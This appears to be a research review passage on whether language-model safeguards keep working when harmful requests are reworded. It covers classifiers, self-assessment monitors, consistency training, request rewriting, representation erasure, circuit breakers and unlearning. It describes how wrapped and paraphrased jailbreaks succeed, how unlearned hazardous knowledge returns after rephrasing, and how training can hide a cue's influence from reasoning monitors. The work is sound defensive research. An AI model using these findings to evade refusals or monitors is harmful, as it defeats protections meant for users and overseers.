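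The testers could word their requests however they liked, so these trials include rewording but do not measure its effect separately. The main results for Claude and Gemini also do not include an error rate for translated requests, so they do not show how well these detectors work across languages.

Newer systems can also have high false-alarm rates. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it expected its biology classifiers to block many legitimate questions and send them to a less capable model. It accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in such classifiers. The system was meant to match or exceed what all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme could find together.

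### Asking the model instead

The models that Wang and colleagues studied could recognise harmful requests that the probes missed, at least when asked. Anthropic now uses this ability to monitor Claude. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, self-assessment, in which Claude receives a short instruction after each answer to judge whether the conversation involves potential harm. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more tokens.

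With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94 per cent of those it marked as high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. That rate still produces many false alarms if harm is rare. If 100 in 100,000 conversations are harmful, a detector with these error rates flags 78 of them and 999 harmless ones, so its flags need checking. The figures also measure agreement with another classifier, so if both fail to flag a harmful conversation because of its unusual wording, it doesn't count as a miss.

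Another approach translates hidden states into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. Unlike a probe, which detects only what it was trained to detect, a description can reveal something that nobody thought to look for. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so. However, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so descriptions can be false or hard to read, and the researchers had to check their findings with other methods.

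Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitoring hidden states is becoming more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Monitors that read only a model's answers and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems.

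## Which safety interventions still work when a request is reworded?

A safeguard that responds to content should make the same decision whenever only the form of a request changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this property counterfactual invariance and define it mathematically. Let X be a request and Z its form, and let X(z) be the version of the request that would exist if its form were z and everything else stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to form if, for any two forms z and z′,

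f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

A detector that flags every request, or none, is unaffected by rewording. This invariance is therefore useful only in a safeguard that also stops harmful requests and lets harmless ones through.

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) defines a related property for chat models, which holds when a safe response to one version of a request guarantees a safe response to every equivalent version. Equivalent versions must have the same meaning and be equally harmful. Researchers can establish that the meaning is the same by using a transformation that reasonably preserves it, such as translation, or by comparing the versions' embeddings. Comparing embeddings could mislead, because Denning and colleagues found that models can represent a sentence as closer to one with the roles reversed than to its paraphrase.

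### Why nobody can test every wording

Counterfactual invariance covers every possible version of a request, but a dataset usually contains only one. Researchers have to write the others, so they can test only the variations they think of. Their quality checks narrow the range further. When Zhou and colleagues paraphrased requests by translating them into another language and back, they looked for paraphrases that were between 30 and 88 per cent similar to the original text and flagged anything less similar as a possible change of meaning. This check is sensible, but it favours paraphrases that reuse much of the original wording.

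Ordinary data can still reveal some failures. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant classifier's output must be statistically independent of form, either across all inputs or only among inputs with the same true label, depending on how the data arose. The distinction matters if, for example, harmful requests are more often questions than commands, because an invariant detector will then flag more questions overall. Researchers should therefore compare how often it flags questions and commands among harmful requests, and separately among harmless ones.

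A classifier that fails the appropriate test is not invariant to rewording, but passing the test does not prove that it is. Suppose a detector is given two harmful requests, each written once as a command and once as a question. It flags the first request only when it is written as a command, and the second only when it is written as a question. It therefore flags half the commands and half the questions, so its output is independent of form, but its decision on each request changes with the wording.

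A more direct measure is the share of requests that a model handles correctly in every version. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, used it to test several leading models. GPT-5.2 handled 85.1 per cent of individual safety prompts correctly, but it handled every version correctly for only 26.5 per cent of requests. Occasional failures can cause such a gap. If a model has an 85 per cent chance of handling each of eight versions correctly, and the results are independent, it will handle all eight correctly only about 27 per cent of the time (0.85⁸).

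### Training a model to give the same answer

SafeStyle and grammatically varied safety data add refusals in more forms to the training set. Consistency training instead uses a model's good behaviour on one version of a request to correct its behaviour on another. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired each direct harmful request with a "wrapped" version that surrounds it with other text, such as role-play instructions. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the direct request but answered the wrapped one.

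They compared two ways of training on these pairs. Output consistency training teaches the model to answer the wrapped request as it originally answered the direct one. If y is that original answer, the loss is

L = −log p(y | wrapped request)

Activation consistency training works on hidden states instead. If h is a hidden state of the model in training and h₀ the corresponding hidden state of the original model, the loss is

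L = average of |h(wrapped) − h₀(direct)|²

The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. The target h₀ stays fixed, so training can reduce the loss only by changing how the model processes the wrapped request.

The table shows some of the results as percentages. Each wrapped request counts as one attempt. The harmless requests in the last two columns sound harmful or resemble attacks, so they are a hard test for false refusals.

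| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildGuardTest attacks that succeeded | XSTest harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, output consistency | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, activation consistency | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
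| Gemma 3 27B, output consistency | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, activation consistency | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100 |

Output consistency stopped many more attacks, but it made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Activation consistency caused fewer false refusals but left many attacks working. It did much better on the older Gemma 2 27B, where it cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3 to 13.5 per cent without reducing the share of harmless requests answered. The two sets of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 requests, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Irpan and colleagues also did not use a standard remedy for false refusals, which is to train on harmless requests that look harmful.

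A model can give the same answer to two wordings of a request while representing them differently. In a related experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give consistent outputs. The hidden states for the two versions of a prompt moved further apart during training. Training for consistent outputs can therefore work by teaching the model a suitable response to each familiar wrapper, without making its representation of the request less dependent on form. The tests pooled results for wrappers seen in training and new ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement extends to new wrappers.

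A wrapped request also differs from a reworded one because it usually contains the original words. A paraphrase may contain none of them, so activation consistency can match only the closing tokens of the chat template. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states group by whether the model refuses at those tokens, but by whether the request is harmful at the end of the instruction. Matching only the closing tokens might therefore correct the decision to refuse without improving the model's recognition of harm.

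The method also depends on the original behaviour being good. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data because a model could otherwise learn to be consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that this kind of training can worsen problems a model already has.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

In output consistency training, the model imitates answers that researchers collected before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this encourages it to memorise the surface form of the examples. In their version, the model writes a new answer to the altered request at each step of training. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that answer as if it were answering the direct request. The difference between the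 two models at each token is

δ = log p(token | altered request, model in training) − log p(token | direct request, original model)

Suppose the model in training begins its answer with "Sure", a word it gives a probability of 60 per cent. After the direct request, the original model would give that word only 0.6 per cent. Then δ = log 100 ≈ 4.6, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If both models give a word the same probability, its δ is 0. Training therefore corrects the mistakes the model currently makes.

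The researchers trained three models on 100 harmful requests, then tested them on 100 others disguised by the same automated method. Without the training, 32 to 38 per cent of the disguised requests succeeded, counting each as one attempt. With it, 0 to 1 per cent did, compared with 0 to 4 per cent for ordinary output consistency. The test shows that both methods extend to new requests, but it did not include new kinds of disguise.

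A harder test used an attacking model that trained against each target model and learned from its successes. Its attacks succeeded on about 97 per cent of the test requests against the undefended models, and on about 1 per cent or fewer against the models with the new training. The paper gives conflicting figures for ordinary output consistency. It gives 87 per cent as the defence's success rate in the abstract and as the attacker's in the introduction, but the results section reports that the attacker succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. If the last figure is right, the new method has a fairly small advantage over it against attacks.

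The new method has a clearer advantage in preserving other abilities. Ordinary output consistency reduced the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, and made it refuse many more harmless requests. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability, but it takes more computing power because the model has to keep writing new answers.

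### When consistency hides the influence of wording

Training a model to give identical answers can also make its dependence on form harder to see. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions with an added cue favouring a wrong answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to answer as if the cue were absent, then tested them on five kinds of cue not used in training.

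Output consistency training made Llama follow the new cues less often, but it didn't help gpt-oss-20b on average and made it more susceptible to one cue. When a cue changed an answer, both models became less likely to mention the cue in their reasoning. The target answers never mentioned a cue, so the training penalised the models for mentioning one as well as for following it. A developer who monitors a model's reasoning would therefore be less likely to notice that a cue had changed an answer.

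Their alternative, rate matching, controls only how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose a model chooses the suggested answer 40 per cent of the time with the cue and 5 per cent of the time without it. Each response to the question with the cue earns the reward

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where p = 0.40 is the current rate, p₀ = 0.05 is the target, and T is 1 if the response follows the cue and 0 otherwise. A response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that does not earns −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the response mentions the cue.

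Rate matching reduced the influence of the new cues on both models, and neither became less likely to mention them. However, gpt-oss-20b mentioned the cue used in training less often. The method needed only 64 training questions, but 256 responses to each. A developer could use it to make a model refuse every version of a harmful request equally often, but Imran and colleagues tested it only on sycophancy, so its effect on refusals is unknown.

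### Pulling weak forms towards a strong one

A model trained to be equally safe across all forms of a request can get there by becoming worse at the forms it already handles well. Suppose its error rate is 10 per cent on multiple-choice versions of a safety task and 50 per cent on open-ended ones. If training penalises the difference between the two rates, raising the first reduces the penalty as much as lowering the second by the same amount.

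*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* closes this loophole with anchor invariance regularisation (AIR). The anchors are versions whose answers a simple rule can check, such as multiple-choice questions. Another language model has to judge the open-ended versions, and its judgements are less reliable. For an open-ended version with expected error R and an anchor with expected error R₀, the penalty is

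(R − R₀)²

During each update, the penalty treats R₀ as a constant. It can therefore change only the model's behaviour on the open-ended version.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B with this penalty, with a symmetric penalty on all differences, and with neither. They built the unfamiliar test prompts using different models and procedures from those used for the training prompts. The table shows the percentage of safety prompts handled correctly, then the percentage of requests handled correctly in every version.

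| Training | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96.9 / 71.2 | 73.0 / 13.7 |
| Symmetric penalty | 82.2 / 35.4 | 62.3 / 8.8 |
| AIR | 98.5 / 84.6 | 88.2 / 60.8 |

The symmetric penalty made the model worse on both sets, as expected from the loophole. AIR raised the share of unfamiliar requests that the model handled correctly in every version from 13.7 to 60.8 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that a training method can improve consistency on forms not used in training. The model still failed on at least one version of about two-fifths of the requests. The safety set came from AdvBench, which contains only harmful requests, so a tendency to refuse too much would not lower the score on the open-ended versions.

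AIR also reduced the average distance between the hidden states of different versions of a request from 86.5 to 71.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the model represents the shared intent more consistently. To confirm this, they would need to show that requests with different intents stayed as far apart as before, because a general shrinking of the hidden states would also reduce the distance between versions of the same request.

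The choice of anchor also matters. Epifantsev and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused hazardous questions in multiple-choice form, so using that behaviour as the anchor for its other answers would make the model less safe.

### Rewriting the request first

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate system rewrite each request in a standard form before the model decides whether to refuse it. If this system turns every version of a request into the same text, the model will make the same decision for all of them, however sensitive it is to wording. The difficulty is then in building a rewriting system that recognises equivalent versions and preserves everything relevant to harm.

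Broomfield and colleagues rewrite inputs as plain English instructions, because safety training covers this form well. Their system can also convert text split across several messages or images into a single instruction. They report that rewriting substantially increased refusals of harmful inputs without causing too many refusals of harmless ones. They recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the model it protects, because a weaker one might fail to understand a request that the protected model could answer.

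The best standard form for rewriting requests may differ between models. Klerings and colleagues found that existing models refused harmful commands more reliably than conditionals, which would favour rewriting every request as a command. But after they trained a model on safety examples in varied grammatical forms, commands had the highest attack success rate. A developer therefore needs to retest the standard form whenever the model's safety training changes.

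Rewriting can also remove legitimate context. "I've lost my keys. How do I get into my house?" might become "Explain how to get into a locked house", which sounds more suspicious. Wang, Wan and Wang (2026), in *SRD-GUARD*, address this by comparing several rewrites with the original. Their system writes five more direct versions and has four language models rate all six texts for risk from 0 to 10. It averages the four ratings for each text, then decides as follows:

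- If any text scores 6 or more, it blocks the request.
- If every text scores below 3, it passes on the original.
- In other cases, it passes on a text with a safety warning. This is the riskiest rewrite if the rewrites score higher on average than the original, and the original if they don't.

For example, suppose the original scores 2.5 and the rewrites score 3.5, 4, 4, 4.5 and 5. The rewrites average 4.2, so the system sends the one that scored 5. It uses the highest-scoring rewrite because the researchers found that a model is more likely to recognise and refuse a harmful request in its most explicit version.

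Across three kinds of attack, the system stopped an average of 91.4 per cent of attacks on a version of Llama 3 8B without safety training and all of those on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the system, the two models refused 8 and 12 per cent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, about 2 percentage points more than without it. The attacks disguised requests with added context or unusual formats, so these figures don't measure how well the system handles ordinary paraphrases.

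The method takes considerable computation, since every request needs five rewrites and 24 risk ratings. Checking more versions also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each of six texts had an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly triggering a block, the system would block about 11 per cent of harmless requests (1 − 0.98⁶). The small increase in refusals suggests that false alarms were rarer than this or tended to occur together on the same requests.

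*SAID* (2025) has the protected model summarise the user's goal in one sentence, ignoring any story or unusual formatting around it. It then checks whether the model begins to refuse the summary, which makes the check less dependent on how the user words the request. The instruction to summarise doesn't mention harm, which helps avoid unnecessary refusals. However, the check depends on how the model words its refusal, because it looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry".

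Paraphrasing also delays the answer. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) considers paraphrasing emails and other retrieved text before Gemini reads them. The model can't start its answer until the paraphrase is ready, whereas an ordinary detector can run while the model prepares its answer, and the service can discard that answer if the detector raises an alarm. The paraphrasing model may also refuse to rewrite the text, leaving the main model with a refusal in place of the email.

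### Erasing form from the hidden state

A developer could remove the form subspace from a model's hidden states before passing them to a detector, instead of rewriting the text. LEACE equalises the average hidden states of the labelled forms, so that no linear classifier can detect the form. Because this guarantee applies only to averages, rewording an individual request can still change the detector's output.

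The earlier example of a detector confused by sentence type shows the difference. Each hidden state has one number for harm (1 if the request is harmful, −1 if it isn't) and one for sentence type (2 for questions, −2 for commands). Suppose there are equal numbers of questions and commands, and 80 per cent of the questions but 20 per cent of the commands are harmful. The average harm value is 0.6 for questions and −0.6 for commands.

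LEACE equalises the averages by setting the number for sentence type to zero, subtracting 0.6 from the harm value of every question, and adding 0.6 to the harm value of every command.

| Request | Harm value before | Harm value after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | 1 | 0.4 |
| Harmful command | 1 | 1.6 |
| Harmless question | −1 | −1.6 |
| Harmless command | −1 | −0.4 |

After the erasure, questions and commands both average zero. But a harmful request scores 0.4 as a question and 1.6 as a command, even though both had the same harm value before. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss every harmful question. The erasure made the score depend on form because it removed the real difference in harm between the questions and commands in the data, along with the difference in form. If all the questions were harmful and all the commands harmless, the erasure would give every request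 a harm value of zero.

If the same proportion of questions and commands were harmful, the erasure would remove sentence type and leave harm unchanged, but an ordinary probe trained on such balanced data wouldn't need it. A better way to use erasure is to write each request as both a question and a command, then estimate the form subspace from these pairs. The average difference within the pairs is (0, 4), which contains only sentence type, whatever the proportion of harmful requests. Holstege and colleagues address the same problem with a method that preserves the link between hidden states and the label one wants to keep.

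Erasure's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but the later layers of a language model can combine information in more complex ways. It also covers only the forms that researchers have labelled, and Klerings and colleagues point out that nobody has a complete list of the features that wrongly affect refusal. Imran and colleagues note that interpretability tools cannot yet reliably remove unwanted features from a model's representations. Erasure is therefore better suited to correcting a detector's dependence on a known form, such as sentence type, than to protecting a model against rewording in general.

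### Disrupting harmful representations

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are meant to act on harmful content itself. Training changes the hidden states that a model computes for harmful material until they no longer resemble the original ones, so that the model cannot continue coherently. If h₀ is the original hidden state and h the new one, the loss for harmful examples is

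max(0, cos(h₀, h))

This loss reaches zero when the two vectors are at right angles. A second loss keeps the hidden states for harmless examples close to their original values. If models represented harm the same way regardless of wording, training on some harmful examples would also protect against differently worded ones.

Klerings and colleagues found that harmful commands triggered the circuit breakers, while other grammatical forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. They conclude that circuit breakers do not remove the models' sensitivity to syntax. But an ordinary refusal is still safe, so this doesn't show that changing the grammar made the models unsafe.

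The circuit breakers themselves depended on the form of the request. When they failed to activate, the model had to rely on its earlier refusal training, which is also sensitive to grammar in many models. Klerings and colleagues suggest that models may process different grammatical forms through different internal pathways. Training circuit breakers on a wider range of forms might help, but the method would then resemble others that add more forms to the training data.

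The main drawback is false refusals. Klerings and colleagues report that later methods of the same kind often have this problem too, including one by Simko and colleagues (2025) that uses contrastive training to change how models represent harmful requests.

These repairs may be incomplete partly because the problem appears early in training. Klerings and colleagues examined successive versions of Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 and found that the differences between grammatical forms were already present after the first stage of instruction training. Later stages reduced the gap for some forms and widened it for others. More of the usual safety training therefore doesn't reliably correct a dependence on grammar that the model learned earlier.

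### Removing the knowledge

The methods so far are meant to make a model recognise or refuse a harmful request in any wording. Machine unlearning is instead meant to remove the knowledge needed to answer the request. If a model really had no knowledge of how to make a particular weapon, no paraphrase or translation of the request could retrieve it.

A network spreads its knowledge over many weights, so developers cannot delete a fact directly. Instead, they usually train the model to give poor answers on a chosen subject while preserving its performance elsewhere. Negative preference optimisation, for example, makes the unwanted answers less probable. This can teach the model to stop answering familiar questions while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. A test that repeats the wording used in training does not show whether the knowledge has been removed or only suppressed.

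Tests with reworded questions suggest that unlearning often suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two well-known unlearning methods on hazardous knowledge. Rephrasing a question in simple ways, or first showing the model a few example questions, could raise its accuracy more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data restored almost all of the model's original performance, which would be hard to explain if the knowledge were gone.

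Unlearning can also fail when a request is translated. In *Every Language Counts*, Lu and Koehn (2024) trained multilingual models on false information and then tried to remove it. The information had spread between languages, and unlearning it in English alone did not remove it from the others. They had to train against the unwanted answers both in English and in the language in which the model had first learned them. These studies predate the newest models and methods, but they show why developers need to test an unlearning method in other wordings and languages before treating the knowledge as gone.

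Even successful unlearning would protect only against harms that require specialised knowledge, such as help with a weapon, and a model needs none to write a threatening letter. Removing dangerous knowledge can also remove useful knowledge of the same subject, so the model answers legitimate questions wrongly instead of refusing them. Irpan and colleagues tried negative preference optimisation as a defence against jailbreaks, but could not get it to work well despite extensive tuning.

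Unlearning may still have an advantage over refusal training because it doesn't require the model to learn which requests to refuse. According to Klerings and colleagues, *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that particular question words were correlated with the labels "safe" and "unsafe" in the fine-tuning data for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A model that learns this spurious correlation may answer a harmful question, or refuse a harmless one, because of its opening word.

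Chen and colleagues used unlearning to train against the harmful answers themselves, without teaching the model a biased link between a type of question and a refusal. This removed one source of dependence on wording and reduced both successful attacks and unnecessary refusals. The harmful knowledge may remain in the model, so the method needs the same tests with paraphrases and translations as any other unlearning method.
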